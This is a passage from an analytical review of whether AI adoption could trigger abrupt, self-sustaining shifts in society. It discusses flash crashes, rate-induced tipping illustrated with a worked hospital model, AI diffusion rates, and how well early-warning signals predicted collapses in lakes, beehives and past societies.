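The clearest claim of an abrupt shift concerns financial markets before the era of language models. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson and colleagues identified 18,520 crashes and spikes in American share prices between 2006 and 2011, each lasting less than 1.5 seconds. They argued that markets shift abruptly from mixed trading by people and machines to an all-machine phase at timescales too short for people to react, below about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. Because the phases are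 defined by timescale, a market can be in both on the same day. The finding is therefore not evidence of a regime shift over time, even if their explanation is right.

It is also in doubt whether feedback between trading programs explains mini flash crashes. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, examined 5,529 of them in the shares of large American companies in 2007 and 2008. In about 60% of these crashes, a single large order moved the price by at least 0.5%, and a total move of 0.8% was enough to count as a crash. A person could have placed such an order, so feedback between programs was not necessary. The data recorded time only to the second, which limited what the researchers could see within a crash.

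Braun and colleagues also measured recovery, which few studies of people have done. After one trade, about a quarter of the prices had moved at least 80% of the way back. Over the next 100 trades, fewer than 40% recovered completely, and roughly 30% moved less than a fifth of the way back. But a price may stay at a new level because the balance of buyers and sellers has changed, so incomplete recovery doesn't show that the market itself works differently.

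A better sign of a new regime would be that the events continued after their cause was gone. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* puts their number at about a dozen a day several years later, almost the same as the average in Johnson's data of about 12 per trading day (18,520 events over six years). But fast automated trading also continued, so this doesn't show that the events would continue without it.

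Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) report abrupt change in populations of language models, where committed minorities tipped the whole group from one shared convention to another. A convention is a plausible regime, because each member does better by doing what the others do. The decisive test of whether the change is self-sustaining would be to remove the committed minority after the switch and see if the new convention held. Even then, the result would apply to models in an experiment, not to a society.

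### Slow change and young workers

Most measured effects of AI on people show no sign of a sudden jump. Slow change could still end in a lasting loss, and this seems most likely at work. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes a possible sequence in software firms. AI produces convincing code, so managers conclude that it has replaced programming skill, and they hire fewer people. Experienced staff then spend more time checking the AI's work and have fewer juniors to train. The firm still looks productive, but it has fewer and fewer people who could rescue it in a crisis.

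Rohde combines existing research and offers no new measurements of this sequence. Studies of young workers' employment published in 2026 have conflicting results, so it isn't settled how far AI has reduced their hiring. Even a clear reduction would not by itself show that a threshold had been passed. Firms might resume hiring when they ran short of experienced staff, and the missing skills would return after some years of training. The loss would become self-sustaining if firms wanted to train juniors again but no longer had enough people able to teach them. To test for this, researchers would need to study firms or occupations that cut junior hiring and later tried to reverse the decision.

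### Which claims the evidence supports

| Evidence | Did AI or automation cause a change? | Was it abrupt? | Did it outlast its cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students using ChatGPT | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Endoscopists' unaided detection | Disputed | Not tested | No lasting loss found after short use |
| Stack Overflow activity | Probably | Not established | Not tested |
| School mathematics scores | Not established | No | Not tested |
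| Ultrafast market events | Disputed | Yes | Not tested, since fast trading continued |
| Conventions among language models | Yes, in experiments | Yes | Depends on removing the minority |
| Young workers' employment | Mixed results | Not established | Not tested |

The models are a further reason to take self-sustaining change seriously, but only if certain conditions hold, and nobody has measured these in a real profession. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people must cut their effort very sharply when it benefits them less. In Battu's, capable people must learn much faster than less capable ones, and people who have lost a skill completely must be unable to regain it. Researchers could test both before any collapse by measuring how much less doctors study a case when an AI has already given them an answer, and how quickly doctors of different ability regain their skills when they work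 alone.

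## What if AI changes conditions faster than a society can adjust?

A society might be able to cope with any amount of AI but not with the speed at which it arrives. This would be rate-induced tipping, a regime shift that happens because conditions change too fast, even though the society could survive every level they pass through. In Battu's model, by contrast, too much AI removes the high regime no matter how gradually people adopt it.

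England came close to a blackout in 1990 because of how fast electricity demand rose, rather than how high it went. *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* (Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues, 2023) recounts that electricity controllers had prepared for high demand at the end of a football semi-final but had not expected extra time and penalties. When the match finally ended, demand rose so rapidly that they had too little time to react.

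In the picture of the ball and the landscape, the pressure moves the valley sideways without changing its shape. If the valley moves slowly, the ball rolls along with it. If it moves fast enough, the ridge passes beneath the ball, which then rolls down the far side. Ritchie and colleagues check whether a system's old resting place lies outside the basin that exists at the new level of pressure. If it does, a fast enough change will tip the system. In the examples they studied, a system whose old resting place stayed inside the new basin did not tip, however fast the change.

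A system that keeps up with one rate of change can collapse at a slightly faster one. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple climate model in which the temperature keeps up when conditions change at a rate of 0.16 but collapses at 0.18.

### The greatest survivable speed

Suppose a hospital needs safety checks on its AI, such as audits and second opinions, and needs more of them as it hands over more cases. Let y be the shortfall, meaning the checks it needs minus the checks it has, so that a negative y is a safety margin. The shortfall changes according to

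dy/dt = k(y² − μ) + r

Here r is the speed at which the need grows. The other term represents the staff adding checks at a speed of k(μ − y²). If the margin is larger than √μ, they let surplus checks lapse. If the shortfall is larger than √μ, they spend so much time clearing up errors that checks lapse faster than they can add them, and the larger the shortfall, the faster it grows. The constant k sets how quickly checks are added or lapse. The hospital is invented, but *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) analyses the same equation with k = 1.

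While AI use is steady, r is 0 and the hospital settles at y = −√μ. The basin boundary is at y = √μ, so the distance to it is 2√μ. Substituting y = −√μ + x into the equation, where x is a tiny deviation, and dropping the negligible x² term gives dx/dt = −2k√μ·x, so the return rate is 2k√μ. The equation contains only the shortfall, not the level of AI use, so both measures are the same at every level and no level is dangerous in itself.

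If the need keeps growing at speed r, a steady shortfall requires y² = μ − r/k. A stable solution exists only while r is below kμ, the fastest that the staff can add checks. Above that speed, the shortfall keeps growing no matter how large a margin the hospital started with. The return rate multiplied by the distance is 4kμ, so the greatest survivable speed is a quarter of that product.

| | k = 1, μ = 1 | k = 0.5, μ = 1 | k = 0.5, μ = 2 |
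|---|---|---|---|
| Return rate | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Distance to the boundary | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| Greatest survivable speed | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Halving k leaves the basin as wide as before, so the hospital can absorb the same single shock, but it can keep up with change only half as fast. Doubling μ makes up for this by raising the return rate and the distance to the boundary by about 41% each. In Battu's model, a group that did everything five times faster still collapsed after one large loss. Fast recovery matters more when conditions keep changing, because the system has to recover from a little more change every day. A society facing such change needs both kinds of resilience, the ability to recover quickly and the ability to absorb a large shock.

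Change shrinks the basin even when it is slow enough to survive. With k = 1 and μ = 1, a need that grows at 0.75 cuts the hospital's margin from 1 to 0.5 and halves its distance to the boundary. If the hospital then suddenly loses 1.5 units of checks, it collapses, although it would have recovered from the same loss while AI use was steady.

Excessive speed, however, does lasting harm only if it continues long enough. At a speed of 1.5, the same hospital can hold out for about 2.7 time units, while the need grows by about 4.1. At a speed of 3, it can hold out for 0.87 units, while the need grows by 2.6. The hospital can survive any increase in need smaller than 2, even if it happens overnight, because the margin it already had keeps it inside the basin.

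Dividing by 4 is correct only for this equation. Ashwin and colleagues derive a more general rule for systems whose pull back toward equilibrium is proportional to their deviation from it. Such a system lags behind its moving equilibrium by the speed of change divided by the return rate, and it tips if the lag grows too large. Applying that rule here, with the whole distance to the boundary as the largest allowable lag, would give a limit of 4kμ. That is four times too high, because the pull weakens as the hospital moves away from equilibrium. In other systems, the factor depends on the shape of the basin and the path that conditions take.

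### Why turning back quickly can also fail

A government that feared such a collapse might try to reverse the change as fast as possible. This can cause what Ritchie and colleagues call return tipping, in which the system fails to keep up with the reversal. Suppose a hospital has spent ten years replacing its night doctors with AI. It might manage to rehire them over several years, but not if a regulator withdrew the AI all at once.

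The safest speed is hard to guess. In one of their models, the pressure temporarily exceeds the critical level at which the regime disappears, then returns to its starting level. For some small overshoots, the system tipped when the pressure rose and fell very slowly, survived when the change was somewhat faster, tipped again when it was faster still, and survived once more when it was too brief for the system to react. Faster change therefore helps a system get back from beyond the critical level, but it can also move the valley too quickly for the system to follow.

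### Is AI a pressure of this kind?

Rapid adoption alone doesn't show that a society is at risk of rate-induced tipping. Battu's model has no such risk. As long as the high regime exists, its equilibrium lies above one half and its basin boundary lies below one half, so the old equilibrium is always inside the new basin, even if assistance jumps overnight. In the model, collapse depends only on the level of assistance, and adopting AI slowly would just postpone it.

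The speed of change matters when people have to build something new to live safely with more AI and falling behind makes it harder to catch up. Checks on AI decisions might meet both conditions. So might professional training, if experts became too busy correcting AI errors to teach. Nobody has measured how strong these feedbacks are. If falling behind only delayed the benefits of AI or caused temporary disruption, rapid change could be very harmful without causing a regime shift.

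### How fast is AI spreading?

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had more than 200 million weekly users in August 2024, twice as many as the previous November (Willison, *OpenAI says ChatGPT usage has doubled since last year*, 2024). By October 2025 it had more than 800 million (Tech.eu, *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*, 2025). OpenAI announced in September 2026 that the number had passed 1.2 billion (IT之家, *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景*, 2026).

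These numbers are large, but growth has slowed. ChatGPT gained roughly 45 million weekly users a month between August 2024 and October 2025, and roughly 34 million a month over the following year. CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* reports that OpenAI had expected to reach a billion earlier in 2026.

User counts are also a poor measure of how much people rely on AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies* puts the share of Americans who used generative AI at 62% in May 2026. Only about a quarter of those users, or roughly 15% of the population, said they used it every day.

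Organisations have moved more slowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, about three years after ChatGPT's release. These firms employed 32% of workers, because large firms are more likely to use AI. Most adopters used it in three functions or fewer, so they could become far more dependent on AI without the 18% figure changing.

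### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects of AI to take decades, and their policy of resilience assumes that societies will have time to adapt. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Their main precedent is electricity. The economic historian Paul David found that its productivity benefits took nearly 40 years to appear after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers. This lag was measured, but it concerns a different technology and shows how long institutions took to benefit from it, not how long they took to contain its harms.

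In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that people don't necessarily change how they work when a new tool becomes available. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. In a 2024 survey, about 12% of American doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. At that pace, hospitals would have plenty of time to adjust.

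Other evidence supports faster change. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that AI is spreading faster than most technologies in history, many of which took decades to reach a majority of people. Narayanan and Kapoor question such comparisons, partly because early computers were expensive and a chatbot costs little or nothing to try. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a different objection, that effects may be gradual only at first.

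The adoption of thinking models supports this objection. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of these models rose dramatically with GPT-5, when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose between models automatically. Users did not have to learn anything or change their habits. A developer can therefore sometimes remove an obstacle to adoption in a single update.

### When does a slow institution protect itself?

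Suppose AI eventually requires a hospital to add 4 units of checks. With k = 0.2 per year and μ = 1, its staff can add at most 0.2 units a year. If the need grows steadily over 40 years, as long as electrification took, it rises by 0.1 units a year and the hospital keeps up. If the same change takes 10 years, the hospital passes the basin boundary after about eight. In this example, the fastest change the hospital can survive takes between 13 and 14 years.

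An institution that controls its own adoption of AI can limit how quickly its conditions change. A hospital can wait to give AI more cases until it has checks in place, and a factory owner who was slow to install electric motors didn't have to cope with their effects on the shop floor. In such cases, an organisation's slowness delays the pressure to adjust as well as its response, and Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong argument.

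An institution can't slow the change by delaying its own use of AI if other people are already using it. Students can use a new chatbot on the day of its release, before their school has changed its homework and exams, and criminals don't wait for their targets to prepare. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that workers sometimes use AI in firms that have not adopted it. In these cases, a slow institution is more exposed because its need for checks grows at a speed it did not choose.

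Competition can also speed up adoption. A hospital that waits until its checks are ready may lose patients or funding to one that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that instant access to new AI capabilities has removed a buffer that earlier technologies gave people. Early internet users, for instance, gained experience at work or at a friend's house before they could afford a connection at home. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and think this more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

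### What data would decide between the two views?

Researchers would need to measure how fast reliance on AI grows and how fast the same institutions add the checks, training and staff that this reliance requires. One measure of reliance is the share of AI diagnoses that doctors accept without first forming their own opinion. Adoption surveys record who uses AI and how often, which only partly measures reliance.

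A constant gap between changing conditions and a society's adjustment to them would not be alarming, since even an institution that copes with steady change trails behind it. A gap that kept widening while staff worked at full capacity would be a worse sign. The usual early-warning signals may not help, because a system can fail to keep up without first losing its local stability, as *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping* (Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) explains.

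The clearest test would compare hospitals that reached the same level of AI use at different speeds. A health service could assign the speeds by lottery, so that better-run hospitals were not all in one group, and slow the rollout wherever patients were at risk. If AI is spreading slowly enough for normal adjustment, hospitals that adopted it at today's typical pace should do about as well as the slower ones, or catch up soon after their use of AI levels off. If the faster hospitals' results kept getting worse after that point, while the slower ones did well with the same amount of AI, speed would be the likely cause.

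## How well do early-warning signals predict abrupt change?

An early-warning signal is a statistical trend, such as rising variance or autocorrelation, that researchers take as a sign of an approaching regime shift. Such signals have predicted shifts in simulations and in one closely monitored lake, but on ordinary field records they have often done no better than chance.

Most early-warning signals rely on critical slowing down, in which a system's return rate, the rate at which it recovers from small disturbances, falls as it approaches certain kinds of threshold. Researchers could measure this rate directly by disturbing a society slightly and timing its recovery, but that is seldom possible, so they look for signs of slower recovery in its ordinary fluctuations.

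### How slower recovery shows up in data

Suppose small random shocks of strength σ keep disturbing a system near its equilibrium, and deviations shrink at the return rate R. After an interval Δt, a fraction exp(−RΔt) of any deviation is left. Later shocks are unrelated to that deviation, so exp(−RΔt) is also the autocorrelation, the correlation between measurements Δt apart. Per unit of time, shocks add σ² to the variance (the average squared deviation) and recovery removes 2R times the variance, so the variance settles at σ²/(2R), where the two rates are equal.

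Both quantities rise when R falls. The table applies the formulas to the return rates in Battu's model, for measurements half a time unit apart. The typical deviation is the square root of the variance.

| AI assistance | Return rate R | Autocorrelation | Variance compared with no AI | Typical deviation if σ = 0.05 | Distance to basin boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.94 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
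| 0.3 | 1.63 | 0.44 | 1.8 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 4.4 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.95 | about 30 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The formulas stop working in the last row. They assume that the pull back toward equilibrium is proportional to the deviation, which is true only when the deviation is much smaller than the distance to the basin boundary. At 0.58, the typical deviation would be larger than that distance, so a random fluctuation would probably tip the group before anyone observed a thirtyfold rise in variance. The formulas also assume that the system has time to settle at each level of pressure. If recovery takes ten time units and the pressure rises within two or three, the fluctuations have too little time to grow.

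*Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) examines how to use slowing down to forecast abrupt change. An analyst can estimate the return rate, R, as −ln(autocorrelation)/Δt. If the pressure rises steadily, then near the level at which the regime disappears, R² falls along a straight line, which the analyst can extend to estimate where it reaches zero.

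In Battu's model, the regime disappears at an assistance level of 0.583, but extrapolating R² to zero predicts this accurately only when assistance is already close to that level. A line through the values of R² at assistance levels of 0 and 0.3 reaches zero at 0.43, which is much too early. A line through the values at 0.3 and 0.5 reaches zero at 0.54, and one through those at 0.5 and 0.58 reaches it at 0.582. The forecast also assumes that assistance will keep rising, so it would predict a collapse even if the group stayed at 0.5 permanently and no collapse occurred.

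Ashwin and colleagues warn that a trend can fit past data very well for a long time and still not continue. They also show that if a slow system tips and causes a faster one to tip, warnings about the faster system may appear only once the slow one is already tipping.

### The lake experiment

The best evidence for early-warning signals comes from an experiment in which researchers caused the shift themselves. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) describes a lake full of small fish that eat tiny grazing animals. The lake also had 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat small fish, and the team added 12 more in 2008 and 30 in 2009. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake held about 1,300 young ones. The small fish gathered in shoals and hid near the shore, then declined. By about mid-August 2010, the lake resembled a neighbouring one that bass had dominated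 all along.

Floating sensors in both lakes recorded chlorophyll, a pigment that indicates the amount of algae, every five minutes. Each day, the researchers calculated the indicators from the previous 28 days of data. In the lake with added bass, the return rate was close to zero for most of July 2009, and variance was high for much of that year. These signs appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing. The neighbouring lake had the same weather but showed no similar signs, so weather is unlikely to explain them.

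Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they created ideal conditions. They changed the lake slowly, sampled it very often and had an undisturbed lake for comparison. They did not test whether stopping the changes in July 2009 would have saved the old food web, and a signal that appears a year before a shift ends can still come too late to prevent it. Carpenter says in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* that such intense monitoring may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

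### Signals in past societies

Archaeologists have looked for the same signals in societies that collapsed long ago. Downey, Haas and Shennan studied farming populations in Neolithic Europe, using radiocarbon dates from more than 13,000 items at over 2,000 sites as a record of regional population. According to *Statistical study offers evidence of warning signs before Neolithic community collapse* (2016), autocorrelation and variance rose in seven of the nine regions. IFLScience's *Warning signs detected for collapse of ancient populations* gives the example of the Paris Basin, where the population crashed about 6,225 years ago, after warning signs about 6,800 and 6,300 years ago. The earlier sign came nearly six centuries before the crash, so it would have been little help in predicting its timing.

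Seven of the nine collapses had an early-warning signal, but judging how well the signals predict collapse also requires knowing how often they appeared in populations that stayed stable. The study also used signals to predict collapses and reported good accuracy. However, University of Maryland's *New Research By Sean Downey and Randall Haas Uncovers Warning Signs* describes these societies as already known for booms that ended in collapse, so the sample offered few chances for a false alarm.

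*Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) used much more precise dates. Tree rings in old building timber show the exact year in which villagers in what is now the southwestern United States felled each tree. The researchers used the number of trees felled per year as an indirect measure of confidence in the existing order, because they reasoned that unrest and insecurity would disrupt building.

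Their model explains why unrest might last longer before a social transformation. The average attitude A runs from −1, when everyone is content, to 1, when everyone wants change. From one year to the next it follows

A_next = tanh(P + cA + random shocks)

Here P is how serious people think their problems are, c is the pressure to agree with others, and the function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. If c is greater than 1, contentment and discontent can both be stable, because people copy the majority. As P rises, the contented state weakens and unrest after a bad harvest takes longer to fade, until the contented state disappears.

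The records cover five transformations between about AD 500 and 1300, in which people abandoned old settlements, beliefs and styles of building. The researchers looked for trends within each period, usually in sliding windows of 60 years. Autocorrelation rose before four of the five transformations. They compared these trends with 1,000 randomised versions of each record and found that the combined probability of getting them by chance was 0.0038. Severe droughts often passed without any transformation, so drought alone did not explain the pattern.

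The signals were missing before the most dramatic event, when the remaining farmers left the northern part of the region in the late 1200s. Scheffer and colleagues attribute this departure to outside causes such as climate and pressure from other groups. They may be right, but they infer this partly from the missing signals. They also acknowledge the simpler possibility that the last period, for which they had to shorten the window to 20 years, was too short for a trend to stand out from noise. Under either explanation, a Pueblo leader who relied on these signals would have had no warning of the departure.

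### Failures in lakes, beehives and markets

Lakes are the textbook case for regime shifts, so they should be a favourable test. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) gathered long records of plankton from nine lakes. Forty-four series led up to an abrupt shift of the kind that should follow slowing down, and 242 did not. For each method, they removed trends and seasonal patterns in the way that gave the best results.

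Most indicators still did no better than chance. The best general approach combined information from several kinds of plankton. It classified 59% of cases correctly with monthly data and 71% with yearly data, but the uncertainty was so large that even the 71% could be due to chance. The most common approach, which follows one series at a time in a sliding window, was right only 29% of the time with yearly data.

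The signals performed poorly partly because many of the abrupt changes were not shifts between alternative stable states, the kind of change the signals are meant to detect. O'Brien and colleagues examined plant and animal plankton separately in each lake, and only four of the 18 cases looked like such a shift. In others, the plankton may have followed a sudden change in the water's temperature or nutrients. The researchers had to judge each case from observations, so they may have misclassified some, which can make a correct signal look like a mistake.

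*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) removes some of this doubt, because the researchers knew which honey bee colonies had been failing. They used temperature records from ten hives in northern Italy. Five had heavy infestations of a parasitic mite and collapsed. Beekeepers treated the other five, which survived. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the hives that collapsed, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy hives.

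The researchers scored each indicator by how well it separated the two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. With daily data, variance scored 0.32 and autocorrelation 0.48. With readings every 20 minutes, they scored 0.53 and 0.38. A falling average temperature did better, scoring 0.57 with daily data and 0.66 with the 20-minute readings. Ten hives are too few for precise scores, but they are enough to show that a textbook trend can fail to distinguish a dying colony from a healthy one. Temperature is also only a rough guide to the number of bees, and in some hives it stayed steady while the colony shrank.

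The average was probably more useful because, in the researchers' models, the healthy colony shrinks steadily to zero as more foraging bees die, instead of staying large and then suddenly disappearing. In such a system, a fall in the quantity that matters is itself a warning. Battu's model combines both patterns, since capacity gradually falls by nearly half before it collapses. Watching capacity would reveal much of the damage well before the threshold.

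The signals fail in a different way for financial crashes. Guttal and colleagues (2016) examined three American and two European stock indices in the periods before major crashes. Variability rose strongly but autocorrelation did not, so the markets were becoming more turbulent without recovering more slowly. Larger shocks may explain this, because in the formulas, doubling the shock size σ quadruples the variance and leaves the autocorrelation unchanged. Larger shocks can therefore raise variance about as much as moving from no AI to an assistance level of 0.5 does in Battu's model, without any loss of stability.

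Rising variability may still be a useful warning in such a market, because bigger shocks are more likely to push it over a boundary. Regulators could try to limit those shocks, for example by restricting borrowing, whereas if recovery has slowed, they would need to repair whatever normally brings the market back after a shock.

### Why shifts can come without a warning

A single large shock can tip a system that has not slowed down. Battu's group, for example, collapses after a sudden loss while assistance holds steady at 0.5. Autocorrelation would stay at about 0.72 before the loss, so there would be no trend to notice. An observer might suspect a problem because autocorrelation is high, but only by comparing the group with others or with its own past. When random shocks briefly push a system into another regime and back, this "flickering" can itself be a warning. Fang and colleagues recommend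 watching for flickering and for increasingly lopsided data where slowing down does not apply.

Variance and autocorrelation, the usual early-warning indicators, can give false alarms for rate-induced tipping, in which a system tips because conditions change too fast. When Nathaniel and colleagues simulated such a system, both indicators rose in the runs that tipped and also in the runs that did not.

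Some systems recover faster as an abrupt shift approaches. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes work by Titus and Watson, who showed that a pressure can squeeze the sides of a basin together instead of flattening it. Variance and autocorrelation then fall as the shift gets closer. One kind of resilience, the return rate, rises while the other, the width of the basin, shrinks, so someone who watched only the speed of recovery would think the system was getting safer.

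Real slowing is hard to detect in short records. By a standard rule, the error in an autocorrelation φ estimated from n measurements is about √((1 − φ²)/n). An analyst needs roughly 155 measurements at each level of pressure to tell 0.23 from 0.44 with reasonable confidence, but only about 40 to tell 0.72 from 0.95. The signal is therefore easiest to detect close to the abrupt change, when the least time remains. Proverbio and colleagues found the same problem with short records in a simulated bee colony. With one year of data, no lasting signal reached statistical significance, however often they sampled. In a simulation of 10,000 days, they needed about 1,600 days of data to detect one, which is longer than a colony in trouble is likely to have.

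Infrequent measurement has a similar effect. If someone measured Battu's group every five time units, the autocorrelation would be almost zero without AI and only 0.04 at an assistance level of 0.5, then jump to 0.61 at 0.58. Variance does not depend on the interval, but an analyst with few measurements can't estimate it well either.

### Why signals appear without a shift

The formula for autocorrelation holds only if each shock is independent of the last. If a run of bad weather or a long recession produces shocks that resemble one another, autocorrelation rises even though the system recovers as quickly as before. In the beehives, slow fluctuations of this kind dominated the temperature record from the beginning, so a further rise would have been hard to detect.

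Recovery can also slow before a change that people can reverse. Without increasing returns, Battu's model has no threshold, but full assistance still lowers the return rate from 3.25 to 0.25 and raises the autocorrelation over half a time unit from 0.20 to 0.88. The loss in this version would be serious but reversible, yet an observer would see nearly the same warning as in the version with increasing returns, where the loss would be permanent. To tell the two apart, the observer would need to know whether less capable people learn more slowly, which the signal does not show.

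*Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* notes that early-warning signals also precede changes that are not catastrophic, so even a perfect measurement of slowing down couldn't show which kind of change is coming.

Researchers can also create false successes through the cases they choose. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, simulated systems that were not losing stability, some of which collapsed by chance. When they looked only at the collapsed runs, the standard indicators gave an unusually high rate of false alarms.

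This happens because a system that collapses by chance must first drift toward the edge of its basin, where the pull back is weak, so the last part of its record contains large and long-lasting deviations. Someone who picks the record because it ended in collapse will find what looks like a warning. The prosecutor's fallacy is named after a mistake in court, in which a prosecutor treats the chance of seeing the evidence if the accused is innocent as the chance that the accused is innocent. Here the mistake is to infer that signals are usually followed by collapse because collapses often follow signals.

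This objection applies to the studies of Neolithic and Pueblo societies, because those societies did collapse or transform. Randomised versions of the Pueblo records don't fully answer it, because they show what noise would look like in general rather than immediately before a chance collapse. The lake experiment largely avoids the objection because the researchers chose both lakes in advance and caused the change on purpose.

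### What an alarm is worth

Even a fairly accurate signal gives mostly false alarms if the event is rare. In an invented example, a health service monitors 1,000 hospital departments, of which 20 are approaching a lasting loss of skill. The signal detects 80% of these (16 departments) and wrongly flags 20% of the others (196 departments).

| | Approaching a shift | Not approaching one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
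| Alarm | 16 | 196 | 212 |
| No alarm | 4 | 784 | 788 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 212 alarms are correct, or about 7.5%. Catching every endangered department would barely raise that share, because it would add just four correct alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 20% to 2% would raise it to 44%, because only about 20 false alarms would remain.

The lake study provides measured rates for a similar calculation. One method it tested was EWSNet, a machine-learning model trained to recognise approaching shifts. In monthly data, one version detected 92% of the shifts but gave false alarms for 80% of the series without one. Among 44 series that led to a shift and 242 that did not, those rates would give about 40 correct alarms and 194 false ones. About 17% of the alarms would be correct, compared with 15% if series were picked at random.

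A weak alarm can still justify a precaution that costs little. In the invented health service, suppose that having a department practise without AI for a while costs 1 unit and always prevents a lasting loss of skill, which would cost 30. Doing this in every department would not be worthwhile, because it would save an average of only 0.6 units per department. Doing it only in departments with an alarm would save about 2.3 units each, even though 12 out of 13 of those alarms would be false. If the precaution cost 5 units, the alarm alone would not justify it. Proverbio and colleagues make a similar argument for beekeepers, who might benefit from an unreliable warning that arrives a month early. The argument is weaker if false alarms lead staff to ignore the warnings, as can happen in hospitals.

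### What newer methods improve

Some newer methods aim to reduce false alarms from ordinary trends. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) presents one called TIPMOC, based on the idea that variance should rise faster and faster near a threshold. Close to the level of pressure at which a regime disappears, variance grows in proportion to one over the square root of the remaining distance. At each successive level of pressure, TIPMOC fits both a straight line and a curve of this general type to the variance. It raises an alarm only when the curve fits much better three times in a row, and it estimates the threshold as the point where the curve goes to infinity.

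In 100 simulated runs of a system with two regimes, TIPMOC detected the coming shift every time. In one run, it raised the alarm at a pressure of 2.70 and estimated the threshold at 3.19, when the true value was 3.08. Other estimates were less accurate, and those from the earliest alarms tended to be much too low. The method produced few false alarms in the simulations, even where steadily growing noise would have triggered one in a conventional trend test. But it used up to 5,000 measurements, with 100 at each of up to 50 levels of pressure. Random shocks can also tip a real system before it reaches the threshold that the method estimates.

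Machine learning has made more progress on rate-induced tipping. The method of Nathaniel and colleagues fits a simplified model of how a system changes from one moment to the next and tracks the size of the model's errors. For rate-induced tipping, the model also includes the changing outside pressure. Its errors then tend to grow when the system can no longer keep up with that pressure, even if nothing has slowed down. In simulations, the method was better than variance or autocorrelation at separating runs that tipped from runs that did not. It worked best when a neural network chose how to describe the system's state.

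The researchers also applied the method to ten runs of a detailed climate model. In two of them, the ocean circulation that carries heat north through the Atlantic weakened sharply, and the indicator distinguished these from the other eight. On records of a 1996 blackout in western North America, it gave an earlier warning than variance did. But two runs are very few, and the blackout was again chosen because it happened. Users also have to know which outside pressure matters and measure it. Results from EWSNet give further reason for caution. When O'Brien and colleagues used a version trained on rescaled data, the share of shifts it caught in monthly data fell from 92% to 12%, though false alarms also became much rarer. A model trained on simulations may need careful adjustment before anyone can rely on it in a particular real system.

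Spatial signals don't require long records, which are scarce. Researchers measure many lakes or hospitals at the same moment, rather than following one for years, and look at how much they differ. But places also differ for permanent reasons. Suppose doctors at one hospital detect 20% of cases of some condition without AI and doctors at another detect 40%, because their patients differ. That gap could hide any recent change in how much detection rates vary between hospitals.

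Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026), in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, solve this by subtracting each member's own earlier baseline before calculating the variance. They tested this on 40 networks under ten combinations of model and pressure. With the adjustment, variance rose increasingly steeply before the shift in at least 85% of the networks for eight of the ten combinations, and in 60% for the worst combination. Without it, variance sometimes fell as the shift approached. The adjusted signal still worked well when they left out up to 80% of the network's members, which would make monitoring much cheaper. So far, this evidence comes from simulations.

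Masuda (2026), in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, explains why subtracting baselines improves the signal and what the method still misses. The variance across a network is the sum of permanent differences between its members and their current fluctuations, and subtracting baselines removes most of the permanent part. But the calculation compares each member with the average of all of them, so any movement they share cancels out. If every hospital in a country lost and regained skill in step, the variance between them would not change, and researchers would have to follow the national average over time instead. Researchers also have to measure the baselines while the system is still far from the threshold, before there is any sign of trouble.

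## Could an AI-driven transition be detected in time?

Statistical early-warning signals are unlikely to reveal an AI-driven regime shift in time, because they need records that mostly don't exist. Organisations would have a better chance of noticing some shifts if they regularly tested how well people work without AI.

A statistical warning has four requirements. Researchers must know which variable to watch, and they need a long record of frequent measurements. The pressure must rise slowly enough for the system to settle at each level. Recovery from disturbances must also slow as the system approaches the threshold, as it does near the level of AI assistance at which the high regime disappears in Battu's model. The table applies these requirements to three possible transitions.

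| | Loss of human skill | Decline of shared knowledge | Transfer of decisions to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known variable | Yes, performance without AI | Only proxies, such as public answers | Partly, since formal approval can hide who decides |
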